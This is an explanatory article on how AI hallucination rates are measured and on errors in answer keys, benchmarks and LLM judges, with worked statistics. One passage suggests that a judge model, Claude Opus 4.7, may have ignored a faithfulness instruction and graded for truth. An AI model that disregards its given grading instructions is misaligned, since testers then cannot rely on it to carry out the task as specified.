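# Measuring AI truthfulness when the answer key is itself unreliable

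## How is an AI's truthfulness measured, and where can the measurement go wrong?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluently but sometimes state falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. The usual measure is the hallucination rate, the share of a model's claims, answers or whole responses that are false. Truthfulness here means only that the text is true, so an innocent mistake and a deliberate deception count the same.

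To compute the rate, testers must sort true outputs from false ones. They have no direct access to the truth about thousands of obscure facts, so they compare the outputs with a reference, which may be a list of stored answers, a set of web pages or a single document. A test's answer key is the set of stored answers or labels it treats as correct. People sometimes make the comparison themselves, but they often use a checker, which is any automated method that labels a claim or answer true or false. A checker may simply match words, or it may be a large language model, in which case it is called an LLM judge. Errors in references and checkers both affect the published rate.

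### Three ways of grading

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a standard test that checks a model's short answers against a stored key. OpenAI hired people to write factual questions, each with a single answer that does not change over time. A second person answered each question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI kept only the 4,326 questions on which the two agreed. The model under test answers from memory, and an LLM judge compares its answer with the stored one and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, the stored answer to the question of which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup is "Wout Weghorst". The judge should grade that name as correct and "I don't know" as not attempted. "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect because the extra name contradicts the key.

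No answer key can anticipate everything in a long free-text answer, so the checker first splits the text into atomic claims, which *FactCorrector* (2026) defines as short sentences that each convey one piece of information. It then looks for evidence on each claim and labels the claim supported if at least one passage clearly backs it. Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes, the second in 1911 for physics. That sentence makes five claims, about her birthplace, her birth year, the number of prizes, the year of the second prize and its field. The first four are supported, but the fifth is false because the 1911 prize was for chemistry.

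Different methods check claims against different evidence. According to *IUQ* (2026), FActScore, an early method of this kind, uses Wikipedia, while the procedure designed for the LongFact question set uses Google searches. The checking agent in *EAVer* (2026) has web access but doesn't search for every claim. It groups claims by the person or thing they concern, rates its confidence in each claim, and searches only when a group contains a claim of medium or low confidence. A falsehood can therefore pass without a search if the agent is highly confident in every claim in its group.

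An evaluation can check a summary against its source, a text that the model received with its instructions. FACTS Grounding, part of Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), works this way. *Thomson* (2026), a report on further training of existing models, used a version with 860 items, source texts of up to 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and the combined verdicts of three LLM judges. True details that are missing from the source complicate the check. Suppose the source reads "The company opened a plant in Lyon in 2019", and the summary reads "The company opened a plant in Lyon, France, in 2018." The year contradicts the source, while "France" is true but does not appear in it.

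Whether "France" is a hallucination depends on the criterion. Reference faithfulness counts anything the reference does not support as a hallucination, while factual correctness counts only false or contradicted claims. The same distinction applies when claims are checked one by one. The LLM judge in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) labels each claim supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only "supported" counts in the claim's favour. An unverifiable claim may be true, so the share of unsupported claims is not the same as the share of false ones.

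### What one error is, and what it is a share of

The Curie sentence has a hallucination rate of 20% if the unit is the claim and 100% if the unit is the response. The choice of unit also matters over many responses. If each response makes 20 claims and each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, about 33% of responses contain at least one error.

The size of an improvement also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. The two figures are compatible because a response that used to have three false claims and now has two still contains an error. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-5.2, gives both the share of claims with an error and the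 share of responses with at least one major error, which seems right.

Scores based on individual claims also depend on which claims are counted and how much credit uncertain ones get. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that VeriScore, a successor to FActScore, extracts only claims that someone could verify. Leaving out opinions and vague remarks changes the denominator. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026), a study of models that draw on unreliable documents, gives an uncertain claim 0 but an uncertain whole answer 0.25, and warns against comparing the two scales.

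The choice of prompts also affects the measured error rate. Most SimpleQA questions had to draw a wrong answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 before OpenAI included them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and cautions that the resulting error rates should be much higher than in ordinary use.

Then there is "I don't know". Published work uses at least three denominators for wrong answers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides by all questions. *$S^3$* (2026), a paper on making reasoning models more efficient, divides by the questions that the model answered. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide by every question that the model did not get fully right, abstentions included. The raw SimpleQA counts in *$S^3$*, for three variants of one model, allow all three calculations:

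| Variant | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Incorrect, of all questions | Incorrect, of those answered | Incorrect, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 826 | 3,384 | 116 | 78.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% |
| Sub | 682 | 2,969 | 675 | 68.6% | 81.3% | 81.5% |
| Null | 873 | 3,225 | 228 | 74.5% | 78.7% | 93.4% |

Sub is the worst of the three among answered questions but the best on both other measures, because it declines far more often. All of the formulas are valid, but they measure different things. Dividing by all questions gives the chance that a question gets a false answer. Dividing by answered questions gives the chance that an answer is wrong. The version from Jackson and colleagues describes what a model does when it lacks the answer, and its results can surprise readers who mistake it for one of the others. For example, GPT-5 at its high reasoning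 setting scored 81%, although it was wrong on only about half of all the questions.

A model that often declines to answer can also rank lower on accuracy than a model that gives more wrong answers. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested models on *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned 1,000-question version of SimpleQA. GPT-4o answered 34.4% of the questions correctly, and Claude Opus 4 only 19.2%. But their figures imply that GPT-4o answered 62.6% incorrectly and Opus 4 only 16.3%, because Opus 4 attempted little more than a third of the questions.

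All of this depends on the checker recognising abstentions. Some refusals contain falsehoods, such as an invented claim that no clear records exist. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean test of the same design, marks these answers incorrect, after finding that the original grading instructions too readily classed them as "not attempted".

### Truth, reference and verdict

Every grade involves three things that are easy to confuse: what is true, what the answer key contains, and what the checker decides. These usually match. When they don't, it helps to know where the mismatch is, because a better checker can't correct errors in the answer key.

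Usually the error is the model's own, such as saying that van Dijk scored when he did not, and the test is meant to count such errors. But a badly posed question can have more than one correct answer. Jackson and colleagues give the example "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases did, so a model could name a real one and still fail to match the answer key. Their question-writing system narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

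The answer key can be wrong even when the question is clear. When OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 of the SimpleQA questions, some of the disagreements arose because websites contradicted one another. If the question's writer and the second person who answered it both relied on a site with the wrong answer, their answers would agree, the error would enter the key, and a model that gave the right answer would be marked incorrect.

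An error in the answer key can also let a false answer pass. Google DeepMind built its test of models' stored knowledge from questions answerable from Wikipedia, and notes that Wikipedia is a standard source of training text. If an article is wrong and the key repeats the error, a model that learned the error from the article will pass.

Finally, the checker can make mistakes even when the answer and the key are both right. Haas and colleagues used the original SimpleQA judge to grade each response in a set ten times, at a setting that makes its output vary, and examined the responses on which the grades disagreed most. One recurring pattern was a correct answer with extra information. Their example is a question about the governor of Assam in early 1949. The key is "Sri Prakasa", and the response gives that name and adds the date he left office.

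When the answer is a number, the reference answer and the checker are harder to separate. The stored answer to a question about United Nations volunteers in 2019 was 8,282, and the judge marked a response of 8,333 incorrect. Haas and colleagues rewrote the key to accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365, which made the same response correct. Someone has to decide how much rounding to allow, and the measured hallucination rate depends on that choice.

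### The two-by-two table

To see how such errors affect a rate, imagine 1,000 claims whose truth is known, 100 of which are false. A checker reviews all 1,000 and flags some as false.

| | False claims | True claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Passed | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Throughout, a "positive" is a flagged claim, just as a positive medical test signals disease. Some papers on factuality treat "correct" as the positive verdict, which swaps sensitivity and specificity as used below, so their figures need converting.

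Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 of an AI's claims, 100 of which are false. The *true rate* is the share of claims that are false, here 10%. The *apparent rate* is the share that the checker flags as false. The checker misses 20 false claims and flags 45 true ones, so it flags 125 in total and the apparent rate is 12.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points too high. If it had flagged only 20 true claims, the two rates would have matched, even though 40 verdicts would still have been wrong. A plausible overall rate is therefore weak evidence that the checker labels individual claims correctly.

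*Sensitivity* is the share of false claims that the checker flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of true claims that it passes: 855 of 900, or 95%. The *Youden index* combines them:

Youden index = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.80 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.75

The score is the flagging rate among false claims (80%) minus the flagging rate among true ones (5%). A perfect checker scores 1, and a checker that flags at random or passes everything scores 0. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute here because a checker that passed all 1,000 claims would be right 90% of the time without catching any false ones.

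The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged claims that are false, here 80 of 125, or 64%. The *negative predictive value* is the share of passed claims that are true, here 855 of 875, or about 98%. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, predictive values shift with the true rate even when the checker behaves the same way, so a larger share of flags are false alarms when the model is more truthful. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were false, this checker would flag 16 of them along with 49 true ones, and only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

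A tester who runs only the checker sees only the right-hand column, with 125 claims flagged and 875 passed. To fill in the other cells, the tester needs to know independently which claims are false, and in practice that knowledge comes from another reference with its own errors.

### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers face this difficulty whenever they evaluate a new diagnostic test, because they compare it with the best existing test, the reference standard. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) uses "gold standard" only for a reference with 100% sensitivity and specificity, and calls one that misclassifies some patients an *imperfect reference standard*. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* (Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with 200 people, half of them ill. The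 old test detects 80 of the 100 patients, the new test detects 95, and neither raises any false alarms. The old test classifies 120 people as healthy, but 20 of them are patients it missed. The new test correctly detects 19 of those 20, and each detection counts as a false alarm. Its specificity therefore appears to be 101 of 120, or 84%, when it is actually 100%. The old test also underestimates how common the disease is, at 40% instead of 50%.

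Both distortions have counterparts in AI testing. The hallucination rate corresponds to the frequency of the disease, and a flawed checker distorts it. When researchers evaluate the checker itself against human labels, the checker corresponds to the new test and the labels to the old one. A checker that catches falsehoods the human labellers overlooked will then seem to raise false alarms. Lim and colleagues report that this kind of mistake led researchers to wrongly discard a blood test for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. The test's specificity was only 73.1% when judged against bacterial culture. Their reanalysis put it at about 95%, because culture was missing more than a third of infected patients.

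## How often are answer keys and human labels wrong?

People who have rechecked the questions and answers in recent AI tests report that anywhere from about 3% to 30% of the items are faulty. Some of that spread is real, because an answer key is harder to get right for research chemistry than for football scores. The rest arises because auditors differ in which items they recheck, how long they spend on each, and whether they count an unclear question as an error.

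In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used machine-learning test sets. For MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues later rechecked part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which most developers then reported scores, and estimated that about 6.5% of questions were faulty.

### SimpleQA

OpenAI estimated SimpleQA's error rate from the random sample of 1,000 questions that a third person answered. That person's answers differed from the key on 56 questions (5.6%). OpenAI's researchers traced half of these disagreements to mistakes by the third person or the grader, and the other half to real faults, such as ambiguous questions or websites that gave conflicting answers. That makes 28 faulty questions in 1,000, which OpenAI rounds to 3%.

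With a sample of that size, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 4%. A bigger problem is that the researchers inspected only the disagreements, which leaves out any error that all three people shared, so 3% is better read as a minimum. The recheck also produced about as many mistakes as it found in the key.

In 2025, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind cut SimpleQA from 4,326 questions to 1,000 to make SimpleQA Verified. This doesn't mean that three quarters of the original questions were bad. Most of the cuts had nothing to do with wrong answers:

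| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only one question per source page | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Drop questions with nearly the same meaning | 224 | 2,871 |
| Drop questions with nearly the same wording | 207 | 2,664 |
| Drop questions whose source sites use controls on AI companies' crawlers | 809 | 1,855 |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 637 | 1,218 |
| Drop non-numeric questions that are ambiguous or have conflicting sources | 101 | 1,117 |
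| Drop numeric questions whose sources fall outside a 5% margin | 44 | 1,073 |
| Drop questions that all the leading models answered correctly | 73 | 1,000 |

Repetition was a large part of the problem. For example, 119 of the original questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded.

Only two of the steps deal with conflicting or ambiguous answers, and together they removed 145 of 1,218 questions, about 12%. Haas and colleagues found these questions by comparing the stored answers with the original source pages and with the answers of several models that could search the web.

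That is four times OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. When two websites conflict, the key may still match the correct one, so some of the 145 answers were probably right. But Haas and colleagues corrected some answers instead of dropping the questions, and the 145 doesn't include those. The 1,218 questions were also not a random sample, because when choosing which of several similar questions to keep, the researchers preferred those that three leading models had all got wrong.

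This preference tends to raise the share of wrong keys, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and that a model answers 80% of the other 950 correctly. Someone who keeps only the questions marked wrong will keep 190 with correct keys and, unless the model happens to repeat the key's mistakes, all 50 with wrong keys. Selection alone has raised the share of wrong keys from 5% to 21%. The makers of difficult tests nearly always select questions this way, so I expect more of their keys to be wrong.

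### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 2,500 very hard questions in more than a hundred subjects, built with the same kind of filter. A question went to human reviewers only if leading models had failed it. Out of more than 70,000 logged attempts, about 13,000 questions went to review. The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but they didn't have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

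In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, used one of its agents and outside experts to recheck the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at 29%.

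Phan and colleagues then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Several experts looked at each question, and its author could reply to objections. The disagreement rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how many dissenting experts it takes to flag a question. Some of the questions also draw on the contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search can't easily confirm or refute. For the whole public set, Phan and colleagues estimate a rate of 15.4%, based on a sample of 300 questions. They drew this sample after fixing the kinds of fault they had found in an earlier 300.

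In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, its answer and its worked solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because they lacked the evidence or expertise to settle them.

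The 73% includes revisions that changed only the worked solution, which plays no part in grading, so it is not the share of keys that were wrong. The published scores suggest that Zhai and colleagues revised the wording or answer of roughly 26% of the text-only questions. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 percentage points on those questions and by 10 points on all text-only questions, which gives 26% if the whole gain came from the revised questions. The scores of four other models imply the same share. That share still includes questions that only needed their notation repaired.

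The share of answers judged wrong also depends heavily on the subject. Among the questions that failed the first round, Zhai and colleagues judged 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers to be wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they marked most answers uncertain, so a low count of proven errors in those fields may only mean that errors are hard to prove.

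### When the answer key is a program

Coding benchmarks usually grade answers with tests, which are small programs that run the model's code and check what it does, rather than with a stored answer. A faulty test has the same effect as a wrong answer key. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Three software experts independently reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release in 2024.

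OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a recheck of 138 of the benchmark's problems, all of which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

The most common fault, found in 49 problems, was a test that rejected correct solutions. One of these tasks was to make a diagram tool for Python code recognise type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description didn't mention, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail.

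The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model struggled with. The 82 known cases are about 16% of all 500 problems. There may be more among the other 362, especially problems whose tests are too weak to catch bad code, because a model would pass those.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). The two groups differed most over tests that let incomplete work pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents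 in 4.1%.

### Where the errors come from

Some test questions contain factual errors. A chemistry question in Humanity's Last Exam gave incorrect molecular masses, so three protein molecules and three lipid molecules could not add up to the stated total. Zhai and colleagues found that with the correct masses, the sum worked and the lipid matched cardiolipin, a real fat molecule. Other questions cite sources that can't be used to check the answer, though the answer may still be right. Haas and colleagues found SimpleQA questions with dead or irrelevant links, one of which led to an NFT, a kind of digital collectible.

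Ambiguity is harder to separate from error. Another question in Humanity's Last Exam concerned speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by having a draft model propose words that the main model accepts or rejects. Test-takers had to give the share of proposals the main model should accept if the same model plays both roles. The original answer was less than 1, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which follows from the mathematics, and classed the old answer as incorrect. The correction is reasonable, but one could also call the question ambiguous, since the old answer describes real hardware and the new one describes the algorithm.

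Sometimes two answers are both right. P. N. Bhagwati was Chief Justice of India from July 12, 1985 to December 20, 1986. SimpleQA's key gave the length of his tenure as 1 year and 161 days, and the original grader marked 1 year and 162 days incorrect, though that figure is right if you count both the first and last days. Haas and colleagues rewrote the key to accept both answers.

Other answers go out of date. An example in the grading instructions by Haas and colleagues asks how many citations the paper introducing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has received. The stored answer is 120,000, and anything from 118,000 to 122,000 is acceptable. Citations accumulate, so a model with newer information will eventually give a correct number outside that range. A date in the question prevents this, and Phan and colleagues told their reviewers to make sure legal questions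 had one. Outdated answers seem to be a minor problem in Humanity's Last Exam. Zhai and colleagues have a category for questions that later theory has overturned, and it isn't the leading fault in any of the five subjects they break down.

### How often professional fact-checkers agree

Even careful professionals can label political claims differently after looking at the same evidence. Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking sites, checked nearly identical claims that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022. Snopes rated the claim "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False". Both knew that salaries had not changed since 2009, but PolitiFact gave the claim some credit because lawmakers' office budgets had grown.

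Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, found 749 Snopes claims from 2016 to 2022 that PolitiFact had also checked. The two sites gave 521 of them (69.6%) the same rating. The researchers reviewed the other 228 by hand and attributed 98 disagreements to different rating scales, 59 to a difference in focus, and 57 to claims that were not quite the same. Another 13 involved claims that the sites had checked at different times, and one was a real contradiction.

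The disagreement rate is therefore either 30% or 0.1%. The lower figure is fairer to the fact-checkers, although it comes from searching only the disagreements for innocent explanations. The higher figure is often more relevant to an answer key, because a developer who automatically copies one site's verdicts also copies its rating scale, focus and timing.

Smaller studies found similar rates before any such adjustment. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker and found that only one statement in ten had been checked by both. Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025), in *FACTors*, report that the two agreed on 49 of the 77 statements both had checked in that study, or 64%. They also cite a study by Lelo in which five Brazilian organisations agreed on 97 of 142 overlapping checks during the 2022 elections, or 68%. Markowitz,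 Levine and colleagues (2023) compared the *Post* and PolitiFact on false and misleading statements by Donald Trump. They found only moderate agreement on how deceptive each statement was, but no disagreement on the basic verdict. The study started from statements already considered false or misleading, which makes the agreement on the verdict less impressive.

The mix of claims matters in general. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), only 8% of the verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". Two organisations that handed out verdicts at random in that proportion would agree about 85% of the time on whether a claim was true. Statisticians allow for this with Cohen's kappa, which is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

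kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two organisations agreed on 95% of claims and chance alone would give 85%, kappa would be about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most for two-way labels, because chance agreement is lower on a scale with many ratings. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) reports a two-way comparison between volunteers who write fact-checking notes on Twitter and users who reply to tweets with links to professional fact-checks. The two groups agreed on 80.2% of the tweets that both had checked, and agreed far more often on misleading tweets than on accurate ones.

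These comparisons also cover an unusual set of claims. Altuncu and colleagues collected 118,112 claims from the 39 organisations and found only 2,977 distinct claims that more than one organisation had investigated. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that have spread widely and that they have the evidence to settle. Their agreement on those claims is little evidence of how often they would agree on the obscure claims in a typical chatbot answer.

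### Why agreement does not show that the labels are right

Suppose two people label claims true or false, and each gets 10% wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 82% of the claims, and only about 1.2% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If they instead rely on the same encyclopedia and make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every claim, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Sharing mistakes raises every measure of agreement, including kappa, but makes the answer key much worse.

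Annotators tend to miss the same things because they read the same top search results, follow the same instructions and work under the same time limits. In SWE-bench Verified, all 82 faulty problems had passed three independent expert reviews. OpenAI found the faults after asking more engineers to investigate why a strong model kept failing those problems.

Disagreement doesn't prove that a key is wrong either, since the third person made mistakes of their own on SimpleQA. Someone has to check the evidence, and the reviewer who has it may be outnumbered. Phan and colleagues describe several cases in which one reviewer knew of decisive support for an answer, such as a decades-old paper, that the other reviewers had missed. A simple majority vote could have thrown out a correct answer.

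## How reliable are automated fact-checkers?

A checker can be wrong even when the answer key is right. In the most careful recent test, the best LLM judges' verdicts differed from a human's on 12% to 14% of answers when their instructions spelled out what counts as a hallucination. With a different instruction, one of those judges flagged 86% of the answers, whereas the human had found 45% to be false.

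*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compares the verdicts of seven LLM judges and several simpler methods with human labels. The researchers took 300 questions from three public collections: trivia, questions that require several facts, and questions that invite a common misconception. Three small open models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) each answered all 300. One person labelled the 900 answers, looking things up when the stored answer didn't settle the matter.

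### Two definitions of a hallucination

Valjakka and colleagues argue that many checkers measure reference faithfulness when the tester wants factual correctness. They define both formally to show where they differ. Let *a* be an answer, *R* the stored reference and *c* a claim in the answer. "R ⊨ c" means the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, and "R ⊨ ¬c" means it contradicts the claim.

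- **Reference faithfulness:** *a* is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim *c* for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
- **Factual correctness:** *a* is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim *c* for which R ⊨ ¬c holds, or which is specific enough to verify and is false.

The unit is the whole answer, so one false detail is enough under either definition. One of the questions asks which city the River Yarra flows through, and the stored answer is "Melbourne". Four possible answers show how the definitions compare:

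| Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne | Pass | Pass |
| Sydney | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Melbourne, the capital of Queensland | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Melbourne, the capital of Victoria | Hallucination | Pass |

The definitions give different results only when a response contains the right answer and another true statement. Such responses are very common because chatbots seldom reply in one word. One of the tested models, for example, added that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria.

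Faithfulness is often the right criterion for a summary, since the reader wants to know what the source contains. It makes much less sense when the reference is a single word, and people who grade short answers usually don't require it. Human graders in *Judging the Judges* (2024), for example, were instructed to accept "December 20, in Paris" when the key has only "December 20", as long as the extra information isn't wrong.

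### One judge, two instructions

The answers from Mistral-7B show how much the criterion matters. The human annotator labelled 153 of the 300 answers (51%) as hallucinations. GPT-5.4 then judged the same answers under a faithfulness prompt, with instructions to flag any claim the reference didn't support and to ignore outside knowledge. It flagged all 153 false answers and 144 of the 147 correct ones, for an apparent hallucination rate of 99% (297 of 300). Its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity 2%, giving a Youden index of 0.02, so its verdicts barely distinguished false answers from correct ones.

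The correctness prompt distinguished between details missing from the reference and details the reference contradicted. When GPT-5.4 judged the same answers again with this prompt and the same key, it caught 136 of the 153 false answers and flagged 40 of the 147 correct ones. The apparent rate fell to about 59%, with a sensitivity of 89%, a specificity of 73% and a Youden index of 0.62.

Changing the prompt made little difference to Claude Opus 4.7, which flagged 54% of Mistral's answers under the faithfulness prompt and 52% under the correctness prompt. Valjakka and colleagues don't identify why the two judges differed. One possibility is that GPT-5.4 followed the faithfulness prompt literally, while Opus 4.7 graded for truth under both prompts. If so, Opus 4.7 did well here by disregarding an instruction, which would be a fault in a test meant to measure faithfulness.

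The pattern is similar across all three answering models. The figures below pool the published counts for all 900 answers. The annotator labelled 401 of these answers (45%) as hallucinations.

| Checker | Criterion in the prompt | Flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Faithfulness | 86% | 99% | 24% | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | Correctness | 48% | 88% | 85% | 0.73 |
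| Claude Opus 4.7 | Faithfulness | 49% | 89% | 83% | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Correctness | 44% | 86% | 89% | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-mini | Faithfulness | 71% | 96% | 49% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5-mini | Correctness | 44% | 84% | 88% | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B | Faithfulness | 57% | 73% | 57% | 0.30 |
| Llama-3-8B | Correctness | 19% | 35% | 95% | 0.30 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | – | 30% | 51% | 87% | 0.39 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | – | 47% | 69% | 71% | 0.40 |
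| Entailment model | – | 96% | 99% | 6% | 0.05 |

The correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, so the improvement might have come from the extra guidance. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short correctness prompt and a long faithfulness prompt, and ran GPT-5-mini on all four versions. Changing the criterion in the short prompt from faithfulness to correctness cut false alarms from 266 to 60. Adding the decision tree to the correctness prompt made little difference, and adding one to the faithfulness prompt made the results worse.

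When the criterion changed from faithfulness to correctness, GPT-5-mini's misses rose from 13 to 67 in the same comparison, probably because correctness is harder to judge. Under the faithfulness prompt, a judge can flag a long answer merely for going beyond the reference, so it will catch many false details without identifying them as false. To judge correctness, it has to determine whether Melbourne is the capital of Victoria or Queensland, without help from a reference that reads only "Melbourne".

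A further experiment tested whether true additions cause the false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues took 140 answers that two people had both labelled correct and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reduce each to its core answer by deleting words, without rewriting any. Human reviewers rejected two of the extractions, leaving 138 pairs. The shortened answers averaged 16 words, down from 48. Under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the full answers (53%) but only 32 of the shortened ones (23%), so additions account for more than half of these false alarms.

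### Word overlap and entailment

Many papers on detecting hallucinations label an answer by how closely its wording matches the key instead of using an LLM judge. They often measure this with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. The score is usually the harmonic mean of the fraction of the key and the fraction of the answer that this sequence covers.

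Suppose a model replies, "The Yarra runs through Melbourne, the state capital of Victoria, before it reaches the sea at Port Phillip Bay." The reply contains the key's only word, but that is just one of the reply's 19 words, so it scores 0.10. Valjakka and colleagues list earlier papers that treat answers scoring below 0.3 or 0.5 as hallucinations, and this reply would count as one under either threshold.

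The cut-offs that best matched the human labels were far lower, between 0.03 and 0.07. At those cut-offs the Yarra reply passes, but so does a reply of the same length that puts Melbourne in Queensland. ROUGE-L missed 195 of the 401 false answers, the opposite error from the one GPT-5.4 made under the faithfulness prompt. Tuning the cut-off can't fix this, because word overlap doesn't distinguish a true addition from a false one.

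BERTScore compares numerical representations of meaning instead of exact words. It flagged 47% of the answers, close to the annotator's 45%, because its 146 false alarms and 123 misses nearly cancelled out. In total, it was wrong about 269 of the 900 answers.

The entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, had the worst results. The single word "Melbourne" doesn't imply a sentence about rivers and state capitals, so the model flagged almost everything.

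### Limits of the human labels

All of these error rates treat one person's labels as the truth. A second person independently labelled 300 of the answers and disagreed with the first on 29 (9.7%), which gives a kappa of 0.81. The best judges' disagreement rate of 12% to 14% is not much higher, and the judge may have been right in some of those disagreements. The annotators could use AI fact-checking tools, but not as the sole basis for a label. Valjakka and colleagues did not record how often the annotators consulted outside sources.

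How well judges compare with people also depends on the length of the answer. A limit on output length cut off 258 of the 900 answers. On the complete answers, the three best judges agreed with the annotator at a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81, compared with 0.83 for the second person. On the cut-off answers, kappa fell to between 0.53 and 0.58 for the judges, but only to 0.75 for the second person. Length itself seems to be the problem, because the same judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of the shortest answers and 18% to 19% of the longest complete ones. Longer answers contain more claims, so the judge or the annotator has more chances to make a mistake.

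A single agreement score hides such differences. Software engineering studies often compare a judge with one pooled human label. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) recommend grouping items by how much the human raters agree, then comparing the judge with a held-out human in each group. A judge that departs from the majority on items that also divide people is less worrying than one that errs on items people find easy.

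The study also covers only English questions, brief answer keys and small answering models. Newer models make different mistakes, and their false answers may be harder to spot.

### Judges that accept wrong answers

Llama-3-8B, the weakest judge in the study, erred in the other direction, missing 65% of the false answers under the correctness prompt. It had passed a preliminary check with six simple cases, including a right answer with a false detail added, so it could apply the rule to easy examples, but not reliably to realistic answers.

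Much stronger judges can be just as lenient on other tasks. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled all the feedback from six of the models. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If invalid feedback is treated as the equivalent of a false claim, these rates correspond to a specificity above 96% and a sensitivity below 25%.

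Overall accuracy hides this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with those error rates would still be right about 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest sensitivity of the 14 (53.5%) but also the lowest specificity (83.8%).

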